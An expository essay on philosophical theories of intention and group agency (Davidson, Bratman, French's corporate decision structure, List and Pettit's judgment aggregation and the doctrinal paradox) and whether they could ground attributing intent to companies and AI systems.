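# Corporate decision structures and group agency theory as grounds for attributing intent to AI systems

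## What it means to say that a company or a machine intends something

People routinely attribute mental states to companies. Newspapers report that a car maker intends to close a plant, and economists explain a firm's prices by what it wants and expects its rivals to do. Philosophers disagree about how seriously to take this language, and some think companies have real intentions of their own. Peter French bases that view on a firm's internal decision structure, which consists of its chart of roles and the rules that determine when a decision counts as the firm's own. Christian List and Philip Pettit base it on a theory of group agents, which are organised collectives that are agents over and above the people in them.

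Neither theory requires the thing that intends to have a brain, so if a firm can meet the criteria for intent, an artificial intelligence (AI) system might too. The AI system might even meet them more easily, because a firm has to form its view of the world from the views of people who often disagree, and a computer program does not. Or the firm might have the stronger claim, since it contains people who intend things. Either answer depends on what "intend" means, and philosophers have worked that out mostly for individual humans.

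### Intention in a single person

We speak of intention in three ways. A person can intend to finish a book review by Friday, type with the intention of finishing it, and type intentionally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the main task for a theory of intention is to find what unites the three.

In 1963, the American philosopher Donald Davidson gave an account of what it is to act for a reason. A person who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude (usually a desire) towards actions of some kind, and believes that what she is doing is an action of that kind. Davidson called this pair a "primary reason", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will light it.

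Davidson also held that the pair causes the act. He argued from the fact that people often have several reasons for doing something but act on only one of them, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* treats as central to his theory. A woman may have reason to visit her aunt because she is fond of her and also because the aunt is rich. Both reasons would make sense of the visit, so if she visited out of fondness, something else must make fondness the reason she acted on. Davidson's answer is that her fondness caused her to go.

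*Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004) discusses an example in which a man flips a switch to light a room and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar that someone is home. He made only one movement, but he lit the room intentionally and did not alert the burglar intentionally. The same event can therefore be intentional under one description and unintentional under another, so anyone who asks whether an act was intentional has to say which description they mean.

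The causal account faces two difficulties. First, an intention can cause the intended movement without the person moving intentionally. Suppose a man intends to shake as a signal to his accomplice, and having this intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. The intention has to cause the movement "in the right way", and philosophers still disagree about whether anyone can spell out what that way is. Second, as Davidson himself came to admit, a person can have an intention before there is any action for a belief and a desire to explain. Someone can intend to write a review, for example, without having opened the book.

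Michael Bratman, another American philosopher, built his theory on that second kind of case. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) describes human beings as planning creatures. They decide what to do ahead of time, sometimes between equally attractive options, and these decisions guide their later conduct. Desires do not settle what to do in this way. A person can rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing there is time for only one, but it would be irrational to intend to do both. Because plans serve to coordinate a person's activities over time and with other people's, Bratman holds that they should be "strongly consistent", meaning that the person could carry out all their intentions together if their beliefs were true. Intending to do something also leads a person to look for means of doing it, and in Bratman's later work, a person tends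 not to reconsider an intention without cause.

These marks distinguish intending a result from merely foreseeing it. Bratman's example is a marathon runner who knows that the race will wear down his sneakers. He intends to run and to get to the track by nine, so he works out how to get there. He foresees the wear on his sneakers but does not intend it, since he does not look for ways to wear them down or check during the race whether they are wearing as planned.

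Bratman adds that if the sneakers were a family heirloom, and the runner noticed the damage as he ran, most people would say that he wore them down intentionally. Bratman thinks that people classify acts as intentional or unintentional partly to hold each other to account, and not wanting a foreseen harm does not excuse someone from blame for it. The Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick went further and proposed counting every consequence that a person foresees as certain or probable as part of what they intend. Bratman's approach seems better here because it separates claims about a person's state of mind from claims about their responsibility. A company that sells a drug knowing that it will harm a few patients has foreseen the harm but may not have intended it, and the company may be culpable either way.

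Bratman uses a pair of video games to distinguish acting intentionally from having an intention. A player tries to hit a target in each game, one with each hand, and knows that the games are linked so that she cannot hit both. Trying for both still improves her chance of hitting one. She hits the first target through skill, and surely does so intentionally. If this required an intention to hit that particular target, she must also have intended to hit the other, because she was trying just as hard for it. She would then have two intentions that she knew could not both succeed, which would be irrational. But her strategy was sensible, so Bratman concludes that she intended something else, perhaps to try for each.

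Hugh McCann objected that this multiplies intention-like states, and that one could instead treat the demand for consistency as a rule with exceptions. The dispute is still open, but it suggests some caution about inferring intent from behaviour. Skilled, directed conduct is good evidence that an agent acted intentionally, but weaker evidence of exactly what the agent intended.

### What makes something an agent

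A definition that could cover firms and machines has to be more general than either account. The one most often used in this debate comes from List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. An intentional agent, on his definition, is an entity in some environment that meets three conditions:

- It has representational states, which encode how things are (its "beliefs").
- It has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be (its "desires" or "goals").
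- It can interact with its environment on the basis of these states, so as to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs.

In his example, a person wants to drink tea, believes there is some in the kitchen, and goes there to get it. Her desire and belief explain both why she goes and why doing so is reasonable.

List's account is close to Davidson's pairing of belief and desire. It requires less than Bratman's, since its three conditions do not include having plans that settle a question and constrain other plans. An entity could therefore be an intentional agent in List's sense and still have no intentions in Bratman's. Much of the disagreement about companies and machines looks different depending on which standard a writer uses, and writers do not always specify one.

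Computer scientists use the word "agent" even more loosely. The 1995 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook applied it to anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A thermostat arguably meets this definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions and offer their own characterisation, which does not require human-like mental states. They point out that a robot can find its way around a room without having human-like beliefs about it. In current usage, an "AI agent" is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, whether or not it is an intentional agent.

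Functionalism allows List to apply one definition to such different things, because it defines a mental state by what it does in a system, not by what the system is made of. For a functionalist, a state is the belief that it is raining if wet windows tend to produce it and if, together with a wish to stay dry, it tends to make its owner go back for an umbrella. Philosophers call such states multiply realisable because materials other than neurons could play the same role. List describes three kinds of "hardware" for agency (biological, electronic and social) and suggests that a group agent is in effect an AI system that runs on people and procedures. A functionalist cannot rule out intent in a company or a computer just because of what it is made of, but must still show that its states play the required role. A critic can also reject functionalism itself, for example by holding that nothing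 without consciousness can intend.

### Three readings of "the company intended it"

List's example is the sentence "Microsoft intends to increase profits". Many people will take this as shorthand for saying that the managers, board members or shareholders have this intention.

Another reading treats the sentence as a useful fiction. On this view, Microsoft has no intentions, but people find it convenient to deal with the company as if it did. Manuel Velasquez, a long-standing critic of corporate agency, calls this as-if intentionality. Fourie (2026) reports in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that Velasquez distinguishes two uses. In the descriptive use, people notice that a group behaves somewhat as a person would and borrow the vocabulary. In the prescriptive use, which is common in law, a person or group declares that everyone is to treat an entity as if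 it had intentions.

The sentence is literally true on the remaining reading. Pettit defends this reading in *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent*, where he denies that group agents are "mere fictions" and counts them as agents in their own right.

A statement that Microsoft intends something can be read as shorthand, as fiction or literally, and what would make it false depends on the reading. As shorthand, it is false if nobody relevant at Microsoft has the intention. As fiction, it was never strictly true, and people can object only that it misleads. Only the literal reading gives the company an intention of its own, so the statement could be true when no single member has the intention and false when every member does.

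A claim about a machine's intent can be read in the same ways, with one difference. "The model intended to delete the file" might be shorthand for what a developer or user intended, a useful way to predict what the software will do next, or a plain statement of fact. But members make up a firm, whereas engineers only build a model and operators only run it. List calls the first relation constitutive and the second typically only causal. Shorthand about a machine therefore has to refer to people outside it, and in some cases none of them may have had the file in mind.

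### Agency, moral agency, legal personhood and consciousness

Whether an entity has intentions is a separate question from whether anyone may blame it, whether it can own property and whether it feels anything. In actual cases, an entity can have some of these properties without the others.

A dog that hears its lead rattle and runs to the door plausibly meets List's three conditions. It is not a moral agent, because a moral agent can also judge its choices as right or wrong and respond to those judgments. On List's view, a moral agent is responsible only if it also has reasonable access to the information it needs to assess its choices and controls which option it takes. A prisoner whose captors keep her ignorant of what she is helping them do may be a moral agent but not be fully responsible.

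Legal personhood is a status that the law confers. Fourie adopts a description of it as a "formal and neutral legal device" that enables a being or entity to hold rights and duties. Newborns and unresponsive patients have it, although neither can tell right from wrong. Fourie distinguishes it from legal agency, which is the ability to create or change rights and duties by acting. An adult can do this by signing a contract, but a child generally cannot. A company can own property, make contracts and sue in its own name, which shows that it is a legal person but not that it literally wants or believes anything.

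Consciousness here means having subjective experiences. List considers cats, dogs and bats conscious but not moral agents. He thinks that companies, and the AI systems that existed when he wrote, are almost certainly not conscious, but he does not think intentional or moral agency requires consciousness. He thinks it bears on whether an entity matters morally for its own sake. Velasquez disagrees about intention, because he locates intrinsic intentionality, the kind that persons have, in a conscious mind. He could still be right, but since intention and consciousness are distinct concepts, his view needs an argument connecting them.

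It is easy to confuse these properties, especially after a disaster. In 1987 the passenger ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, yet the legal aftermath assigned individuals less responsibility than the deaths seemed to call for. Pettit uses the case to argue for holding companies themselves responsible. List agrees with the aim but warns that wanting someone to blame is not enough to make an entity responsible, because the entity must first have the right capacities. A hurricane may do enormous damage for which no human being is to blame, but the hurricane is still not responsible. The ferry case is even weaker evidence that companies have intentions, because nobody supposes that the company meant the ship to sink.

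### Joint action and group agency

Several agents can act together without forming a new agent. In List's example of a strike, the workers share an aim and together achieve something none of them could achieve alone, but the only agents are the individual workers. Bratman similarly analyses shared activity in terms of individuals' interlocking plans, without a group mind. Each worker intends to strike as part of a plan that involves the others striking too. Fourie notes that Margaret Gilbert, by contrast, holds that people who commit themselves jointly constitute a "plural subject" distinct from each of them.

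A firm is the standard candidate for a group agent. Those who regard it as one say that it has its own beliefs and goals and acts on them through its officers and staff. People in a firm act jointly all the time, for example in board meetings, but List holds that joint action alone is not enough for group agency.

Agreement among members is a poor guide to whether a group is itself an agent. Strikers may be unanimous and still be only many agents acting together. For List, bitter disagreement among a firm's members about its direction does not count against the firm being an agent. Similarly, coordination among several AI agents working on one task does not establish that they compose an additional agent. The trade union that called the strike is a better candidate for a group agent than the strikers are, even if every striker belongs to it, because it has a rule book and an elected executive.

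## The Gulf Oil vote and the corporate decision structure

Peter French set out his theory in the 1979 paper "The Corporation as a Moral Person". He started from a newspaper column in which Tom Wicker attacked Gulf Oil for an advertisement that blamed the energy crisis on society as a whole. French wanted to know what it means to hold a company morally responsible, and he took his main example from Gulf Oil.

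Three executives vote for Gulf to join a uranium cartel, and Gulf joins. Each may have his own reasons for his vote, and French allows that one might vote yes because he has taken a bribe. In French's view, Gulf can still have a reason of its own. If joining the cartel fits the company's general policy, such as increasing profits, then Gulf joins in order to carry out that policy.

### How a vote becomes the company's decision

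A company can act only through people. French used the corporate internal decision structure (CID structure) to explain why some of those people's actions count as acts of the company. Goto (後藤) describes the structure's two parts in *会社道徳主体性（corporate moral agency）をめぐる論争*, a Japanese study of the debate.

One part of the decision structure is the organisation chart, which shows who holds which position and who answers to whom. In the Gulf example, it puts X, Y and Z among the people who make the final decision about the cartel. The other part is a set of "recognition rules" that people in the company use to tell whether a decision is the company's own. Some of these rules are procedural. People at one level may have to decide together and pass the decision up for ratification, and some decisions go all the way to the top. Other rules require that a corporate decision also carry out the company's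 basic policy. French expects to find that policy in documents such as the charter, the mission statement and the top managers' message in the annual report.

French calls the people on the chart "players". He writes that the chart supplies the "grammar" of corporate decision-making and the recognition rules supply its "logic". Goto finds this wording obscure and explains it with baseball. The grammar of baseball includes the two sides, the nine players on each and positions such as pitcher and catcher. Its logic includes the rules that a player who gets round the diamond scores one run and that three outs end a side's turn at bat. Someone who ran the same path on an empty field would score nothing. Similarly, X, Y and Z commit Gulf when they vote in their official roles, but three people voting at a dinner party do not.

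Thomas Donaldson turned the game comparison against French. He argued that without employees and shareholders, a company's rules are only words on paper and contain no more intention than a game's rulebook. Ouyang and Shiner (1995) reply in *Organizations and Agency* that Donaldson means full human intention, whereas French uses a thinner notion taken from Davidson. That seems right as a reading of French. But the game comparison explains only how one person's movement can count as a team's move, and French relies on policy to explain how the team could have a reason for it.

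### The argument step by step

Ouyang and Shiner report Davidson's test for agency as follows: a person is the agent of an event if and only if they did something that was intentional under some description. Suppose Jo intentionally empties a cup that holds your coffee. She is the agent of pouring away your coffee, whether or not she knew it was yours. If Don spills coffee because somebody jogs his arm, he is not the agent of the spill, because there is no description under which he did it intentionally.

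French applies this test to Gulf, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. One event can have several true descriptions. "X, Y and Z vote yes" and "Gulf decides to join the cartel" can describe the same event.
2. Gulf's chart and procedures authorise X, Y and Z to settle the matter by a vote, so it is true that Gulf decided to join.
3. Joining the cartel carries out Gulf's established policy, so it is true that Gulf joined for a reason of its own. In 1979 French took such a reason to be a corporate desire paired with a corporate belief.
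4. Whoever acts for such a reason acts intentionally.
5. There is therefore a true description under which Gulf acted intentionally, and Gulf passes Davidson's test.

French says that neither the executives' votes nor Gulf's decision causes the other, and that if the votes bring about Gulf's membership of the cartel, so does Gulf's decision. He also says that they have different "causal ancestors", since a bribe may have led to X's vote while policy led to Gulf's decision. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are a single event under two descriptions, because whatever caused the event caused it however we describe it. French speaks of two "aspects" of the event, but this would resolve the problem only if aspects can have their own causes.

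The argument depends mostly on the step from "joining fitted Gulf's policy" to "Gulf joined for that reason". Davidson's own work gives grounds for doubting this step. A reason can make sense of an act without being the reason for it, as with the woman who visits her rich aunt. If X, Y and Z had all taken bribes and never thought about profit, joining the cartel would still fit Gulf's policy, but it would not be obvious that the policy had anything to do with the decision.

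French could answer that the policy may have made a difference elsewhere in the company. Perhaps junior staff proposed the cartel because it promised profits, or perhaps a higher level would have refused to ratify a proposal that lost money. The policy would then help to explain why Gulf joined, even though it played no part in the executives' thinking. This seems plausible for many companies, but finding out whether it is true of a given decision requires looking at how the company works, not just comparing the decision with a policy document.

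A further doubt is whether the policy is Gulf's own or its directors'. Michael Keeley distinguished people's goals for an organisation from the organisation's own goals. We can learn what participants want from an organisation by watching them, and what it brings about by watching their joint behaviour, but Keeley argued that neither reveals what the organisation wants. Ouyang and Shiner reply, as they do to Donaldson, that he assumes a stronger notion of intention than French does. Even so, Goto observes that French says where to look for a company's intentions without saying who forms them or how. If Gulf's profit policy is only what its directors want for Gulf, then "Gulf's reason" may be shorthand for the directors' reason.

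French also claimed in 1979 that anything that passes Davidson's test is a moral person. This claim needs a separate argument. Ouyang and Shiner note that French mostly treats passing the test as necessary for moral personhood, and only at the end treats it as sufficient too. His conclusion does not follow if passing is merely necessary, and if it is sufficient, a dog that fetches its lead because it wants a walk would seem to be a moral person.

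According to Garrett (1989), French also argued that a company's responsibility sometimes cannot be divided among the individuals involved, even in principle, and took this to support the view that companies are persons. But this argument infers agency from responsibility, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that companies can be responsible.

### From desires to plans

French revised his theory in the mid-1990s. He stopped calling companies moral "persons" and called them "actors", because he thought the older word had caused confusion. He also gave up the view that an intention is a desire paired with a belief. He reasoned that, on that view, a company's intention would be either a metaphor or the intention of some human who had the desire and the belief. To avoid both results, he turned to Bratman's account of intentions as parts of plans.

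On the new view, something acts intentionally if it has purposes, plans, goals or interests that motivate what it does. *企業の道徳的行為者性をめぐる企業の意図の問題* (Nishimoto 西本) quotes French as saying that planning, the main element of intention, is typical of corporate decision-making. French still uses the CID structure to identify a company's intentional acts. *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency* (Strudler, 2023) quotes a 1996 passage in which he says that an employee's act is an intentional act of the company when it implements company policy and follows the company's procedural rules.

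The planning account suits companies better because it doesn't require anyone to find a desire for uranium profits within Gulf. It also makes Gulf's actions after the vote relevant evidence, since plans in Bratman's sense guide later conduct. If Gulf's lawyers drafted an agreement and its sales managers stopped making offers that the cartel would forbid, that would be better evidence of a corporate intention than the vote alone.

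However, Goto points out that Bratman never meant plans to replace desires and beliefs. In Bratman's theory, plans pose problems and rule out some solutions, and the agent then weighs the remaining options using its desires and beliefs. If Bratman is right, Gulf would still need something like desires and beliefs to choose among the options its plans leave open, and French would face his original problem again.

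### Written rules and actual practice

People in a company often make decisions in ways that do not match its official chart. Danley (1980), in *Corporate Moral Agency*, raises a dilemma for French on this basis. If the CID structure, including the charter, defines which acts are the company's, then a company could never act illegally, presumably because its charter does not authorise it to break the law. If the cartel was illegal, it would follow that Gulf never joined it and that X, Y and Z merely acted in Gulf's name. If the structure is instead the way people in the company really make decisions, it no longer provides a standard for separating the company's acts from everything else people do at work.

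French can reply to the point about illegality that his recognition rules require a decision to follow corporate procedure and policy, and an illegal decision can meet both requirements. Three executives who join an unlawful cartel can follow every step of the authorised procedure and serve a policy of increasing profits. The reply is weaker if the company's written policies include a promise to obey the law.

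In that case, it seems better to say that the decision structure is a matter of practice, and that a practice can set a standard. People who have never seen a grammar book still notice grammatical mistakes. If the staff at Gulf would ignore or reverse a cartel agreement signed by a junior clerk, then the company has a rule about who may sign, even if nobody wrote it down, and the clerk has broken it. The structure then consists of whatever people in the company treat as binding.

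Whether a company's decision structure is defined by its documents or by its practice matters in real cases. Volkswagen engineers, directed by management, built devices that made diesel cars appear cleaner in emissions tests than they were. Strudler stresses that they were not rogues and acted in their official capacities. If Volkswagen's structure is what its people treated as binding, there is a good case that the deception was the company's own act, but if the structure is a set of documents that require lawful conduct, the deception falls outside it.

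Strudler gives another reason not to rely on documents. He imagines drawing up an organisation chart for himself, his reader and Boris Johnson, with policies that allow him to commit a crime, and then painting graffiti on Pasadena City Hall. The act fits the chart and the policies, but it would be odd to say that the three did it as a group. He concludes that a CID structure needs some authority over the people it names, and that French does not explain where this authority comes from. Employment does not seem to be enough. Volkswagen might fire Gustav, who trims its trees, and then hire his new firm to trim the same trees. It seems arbitrary to say that the trimming was Volkswagen's act before he was fired but not afterwards.

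The sham chart example shows that people have to follow the structure, which French could accept. The tree-trimming example is harder for him, but it is mainly about who belongs to a company. Membership matters a great deal for deciding who shares the blame for what the company does, which is Strudler's concern, but it matters less for intention, since whether Gulf intended to join the cartel does not depend on whether its gardeners are part of Gulf. Strudler grants, for the sake of argument, that some groups have intentions, but he denies that the whole corporation is such a group in typical cases of corporate wrongdoing.

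### Acts that begin with members

In his 1983 objection, Manuel Velasquez agreed with French that companies act and that one cannot restate everything a company does as a list of things its members do. He saw a company as a set of positions and relations between them, and held that social rules make the acts of people in those positions count as the company's acts. But he argued that this is not enough to make a company morally responsible or its acts intentional.

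His argument begins with two conditions from criminal law, a guilty mind and a guilty act. To be responsible for something, an agent must form an intention and then carry it out by moving its own body. *The Duo-Dimensionality of Corporate Responsibility* (Axeman, 1990), a dissertation that sides with Velasquez, calls this requirement "mind-body unity". Gulf does not meet it, because its policies result from people's intentional acts and have an effect only when people freely choose to follow them. Velasquez accepts that we may infer an intention from a company's policies and attribute it to the company, but he denies that this makes the company's acts intentional.

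French can accept that every corporate act begins with somebody's movements, because on his account Gulf's decision and the executives' votes are the same event. He still has to defend the claim that Gulf's policy can explain the decision when the executives' own reasons do not.

Requiring an agent to move its own body also looks too strong. A woman who instructs a lawyer to sell her house sells it intentionally, although the lawyer signs the papers. Velasquez could answer that she formed the intention herself and moved her own body to give the instruction. But that answer depends on the plan to sell being hers, so the dispute is about whether a policy can belong to a company in the way her plan belongs to her.

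Axeman thinks it cannot, and adds that French had no right to use Davidson's test, because Davidson never suggested that anything but a human being could be an intentional agent. That is a fair point about Davidson, but it does not show that the test applies only to humans. Ouyang and Shiner also doubt the picture of the mind behind Velasquez's objection, in which a bodily movement follows an inner act of will. They point out that Gilbert Ryle attacked this picture as an account of human beings in 1949. They still think that human and corporate psychology differ, because each person has a view of their own mind that nobody has of a company's.

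In 2003 Velasquez restated his view that whenever an organisation does something none of its members does alone, particular members cause it by acting on beliefs and desires in their own minds. He denied that there is any "ghostly organizational spirit", but French's account does not need one. And, as Goto objects, Velasquez does not explain how many people's separate beliefs and desires become one coordinated act, or how a company comes to have aims that differ from theirs. The CID structure is at least an attempt to explain this. Velasquez's objection seems stronger as an argument about blame than about intention, unless one already accepts that only something with its own mind and body can intend.

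### Crowds, neighbours and companies

French wanted his theory to apply only to some groups of people. In a 1984 book he called a group an "aggregate" if any change in its members makes it a different group, and a "conglomerate" if it can stay the same group while its members change. A lynch mob is an aggregate, and universities, armies and companies are conglomerates. He held that all conglomerates, and no aggregates, have three features: procedures for making decisions, enforced standards of conduct stricter than those outside the group, and defined roles that give some members power over others.

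In *The Central Distinction in the Theory of Corporate Moral Personhood* (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 1990), Pfeiffer argues that this division fails. One of French's examples of an aggregate is the group of neighbours said to have watched passively during the murder of Kitty Genovese. Pfeiffer suggests that they may have had all three features in a rudimentary form. Perhaps a woman on the second floor glanced at a man on the third and did nothing because he seemed unconcerned. Perhaps the tenants tried to stay on good terms with the manager, who could refuse to renew their leases. The neighbours are much less organised than a company, but Pfeiffer takes this to be mainly a difference of degree.

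He also doubts that anyone can identify a conglomerate by its membership. People who retired from Gulf ten years ago may say that it "just isn't the same company". They may insist that the change of staff has made it a different firm if a court has since convicted it of something shameful, but call it the same firm with new people if they are proud of its record. French could reply that the policies and procedures have not changed, but he would then be relying on something other than membership, which was supposed to be the only test.

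Pfeiffer considers the reply that a difference of degree can still be important, since companies survive mass layoffs but mobs do not survive the loss of their members. He answers that the problem goes beyond a few borderline cases. Whether a change of members produces a new group depends on the purposes of whoever is judging, so there is no fixed class of conglomerates to generalise about. He adds that a company so disordered that nobody follows its procedures would still be a company, and perhaps a conglomerate, but would have no working decision structure.

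This is a good objection to French's classification, but it weakens his account of intention less. To know whether Gulf joined the cartel for its own reasons, we need to know whether its structure was working when the executives voted, not whether it is the same company as it was ten years earlier. Pfeiffer allows that the three features might serve as criteria of moral personhood that groups meet to different degrees, and one could say the same of intention. The neighbours would then score very low. They may have had informal roles and cues, and even common interests, but there is no sign that they had adopted a policy that later decisions had to fit.

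### What an entity needs to pass

French designed his account for companies, but any kind of entity could meet its conditions. The entity needs roles that specify who or what may decide a given question, and procedures that determine which outcomes count as its decisions. It also needs a standing policy or plan that was in place before the act, since otherwise anyone could make an act look intentional by inventing a suitable policy afterwards. The act has to fit that policy and, if Davidson is right about reasons, happen partly because of it.

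These conditions do not require brains, bodies or agreement among members. Danley complained that such a loose sense of "intend" would also apply to machines. Patricia Werhane imagined a company called Robotron, operated entirely by robots and computers, with everything that French's CID structure requires. She denied that Robotron would be a moral agent but accepted that it would be an intentional system.

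## Three judges, one contract and the problem of combining judgments

In French's example, the Gulf executives vote on a single question. But most decisions depend on several connected questions, and a group that settles each by majority vote can contradict itself even when none of its members does. This is a problem for the idea that groups have intentions, because an agent with contradictory beliefs has no clear way to pursue its goals.

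The standard example is a court with three judges. By law, the defendant is liable for breach of contract if and only if he had a contract that forbade him to do a certain thing (p) and he broke it by doing that thing (q). The judges disagree about the facts:

| | Contract (p)? | Breach (q)? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
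| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Judge 3 thinks that the defendant did the act in question but that no contract forbade it. Each judge applies the law correctly to the facts as they see them. But if the court adopts the majority's answer to every question, it finds that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it and that he is not liable. This contradicts the law that all three judges accept.

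### From a legal puzzle to a general problem

In *The theory of judgment aggregation*, List (2009) traces the example to a 1986 paper by the American legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, although Vacca had published a similar one in 1921. Kornhauser called it the "doctrinal paradox" in 1992. The paradox is that two sensible ways of reaching a verdict produce opposite results. The defendant wins two to one if the judges vote directly on liability, but loses if they vote separately on the contract and the breach and then apply the law.

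Pettit introduced the name "discursive dilemma" in 2001. List explains in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* that Pettit and the economist Geoffrey Brennan saw the legal puzzle as a case of a broader problem, that a group's judgments may be inconsistent with one another. The dilemma is that the group may have to choose between following its members' views on every question and being consistent.

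The problem can arise without any legal rule. In one of List's examples, members of a government vote on whether the country can afford a budget deficit, whether it should spend more on health care if it can afford one, and whether it should spend more on health care. A third answer yes to all three questions. Another third think the country can afford a deficit, but reject both the conditional claim and the extra spending. The rest accept the conditional claim, but think the country cannot afford a deficit and should not spend more. Majorities therefore accept that the country can afford a deficit and that it should spend more if it can, but a majority also rejects spending more.

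This is possible because three majorities need not have a member in common. Any two majorities in the same group overlap, so a group can't have majorities for both a proposition and its negation unless some member accepts both. In the court, however, judges 1 and 2 are the majority for p, judges 1 and 3 the majority for q, and judges 2 and 3 the majority against liability. No judge belongs to all three majorities, so no judge has to hold the court's contradictory views. According to List, the general condition is that the group has to judge three or more propositions that cannot all be true together but would be consistent if any one of them were left out.

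### The impossibility theorem

A court might hope to avoid the problem by requiring a different number of votes. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, prove that this cannot work in general. They consider every possible procedure that takes the members' sets of yes-or-no judgments and produces a single set for the group, and they ask whether any such procedure can meet the following conditions:

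- **Universal domain.** The procedure works for every possible combination of members' judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.
- **Anonymity.** All members count equally, so the result stays the same if members swap their sets of judgments with one another.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that same proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.
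- **Collective rationality.** The group's judgments are complete, which means that for every proposition under consideration the group accepts either it or its negation. They are also consistent, and the group accepts any proposition under consideration that follows from others it has accepted.

Majority voting with an odd number of members meets all of these conditions except collective rationality. The theorem is that no procedure meets all of them if a group of two or more has to judge two logically independent propositions and the claim that both are true. The court has to do this because the law makes "the defendant is liable" equivalent to "p and q".

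The court's own table is enough to prove the theorem for three members. Suppose that some procedure meets all the conditions.

1. Anonymity means that it cannot matter who votes for a proposition, and systematicity means that it cannot matter which proposition it is. Whether the court accepts a proposition must therefore depend only on how many judges accept it.
2. In the table, exactly two judges accept p, exactly two accept q and exactly two accept that the defendant is not liable. The court must therefore accept all three of these propositions or none of them.
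3. If two votes suffice, the court accepts p, q and "not liable", which is inconsistent.
4. If two votes do not suffice, the court accepts none of the three. Since its judgments must be complete, it has to accept their negations, each of which has one vote. It then holds that there was no contract, that there was no breach and that the defendant is liable, which is also inconsistent.

So no procedure can handle this table while meeting the other conditions, and universal domain requires a procedure to handle every table. The proof extends to larger courts with an odd number of judges if we add judges in pairs, where one accepts p, q and liability and the other rejects all three. With an even number of judges, the votes for "liable" and "not liable" can be tied, so the court must accept both or neither.

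The theorem concerns what a procedure can guarantee, so individual votes can still produce consistent results. If judge 3 had agreed with judge 2, majority voting would have found that there was a contract but no breach.

It also depends heavily on systematicity, which List and Pettit admit is demanding. Judges have good reason to treat liability differently from the other questions, because the answers to those questions determine it, so a group may lose little by giving up systematicity.

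The theorem resembles an older result about rankings. In the eighteenth century, Condorcet noticed that if one voter ranks x above y above z, another ranks y above z above x, and a third ranks z above x above y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings, majority voting included, meets a short list of reasonable conditions. In a second paper, *Aggregating sets of judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) compare Arrow's theorem with their own and conclude that neither follows straightforwardly from the other.

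### Ways out, and what each one costs

The judges can still reach a consistent set of findings if they give up one of the conditions. The following procedures all start from the views in the original table:

| How the court decides | Contract? | Breach? | Liable? | Condition given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on contract and breach, then apply the law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Systematicity |
| Vote on liability only | No finding | No finding | No | Completeness |
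| Vote on liability, then contract, then breach, with earlier results binding | Yes | No | No | Systematicity |
| Vote on liability, then breach, then contract, with earlier results binding | No | Yes | No | Systematicity |
| Accept only what all the judges accept | No finding | No finding | No finding | Completeness |
| Let judge 1 decide | Yes | Yes | Yes | Anonymity |

In the premise-based procedure, the judges vote on the contract and the breach, and the verdict follows from those votes. This always produces consistent findings if the premises are logically independent, but it overrules the two judges who think the defendant is not liable. The judges also have to agree on which questions are the premises. A judge who is surer of the verdict than of the facts may want to reason from the verdict back to the facts, and the logic of the case allows this.

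The premise-based procedure also gives judges a reason to misreport their views. Judge 3 thinks the defendant is not liable, but voting honestly on each premise helps make the defendant liable. If judge 3 votes that there was no breach, the majority for q disappears and the defendant wins. The court then officially finds no breach, although two of its three judges privately believe there was one. List reports a theorem that such manipulation is impossible only if the group's judgment on each proposition depends solely on members' judgments on that proposition, and extra support for a proposition never leads the group to drop it.

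In the conclusion-based procedure, the judges vote only on liability. This gives up completeness, because the court takes no view on the contract or the breach and so cannot say why the defendant won. Strictly speaking, it also gives up systematicity, since two votes settle liability but no number of votes settles the other questions. Sometimes a group is better off without an official reason. List imagines legislators who all want to protect a natural habitat, some for its beauty, some for its biodiversity and some for its religious importance. They can agree to protect it even though a majority rejects each proposed reason for doing so.

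The judges can also use the sequential procedure, taking the questions in order and adopting the majority view on each unless it conflicts with their earlier decisions. If it does, they adopt what those decisions imply. Given the votes in the court's table, they end up rejecting the majority view on whichever question comes last. A presiding judge who wants the defendant to win can therefore ensure that result by putting liability before one of the other questions.

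Groups often have to decide questions one at a time, as they come up. List and Pettit's example is a political party that announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. To be consistent, it may have to overrule what most of its members now think about those cuts or go back on an earlier promise.

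French's theory faces the same problem. Suppose X, Y and Z agree that Gulf should join the cartel only if the cartel is both lawful and profitable, and they divide on these questions as the judges did. Gulf joins if the executives vote on the two grounds and stays out if they vote on the proposal. French can say that Gulf's decision is determined by whichever procedure its recognition rules authorise. But if the rules require a vote on the proposal alone, Gulf has no official view about lawfulness or profit, and it is hard to see what belief of its own could be part of its reason for the decision.

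The remaining solutions also have drawbacks. Supermajority rules avoid inconsistency if the threshold is high enough. In the court's case, it must be more than two thirds. Any three groups that each contain more than two thirds of the judges have at least one judge in common, so the court could adopt three contradictory views only if that judge held all of them. With only three judges, this threshold requires unanimity, and given the votes in the court's table, the judges would make no findings. In a larger group, such a rule allows a small minority to block any decision.

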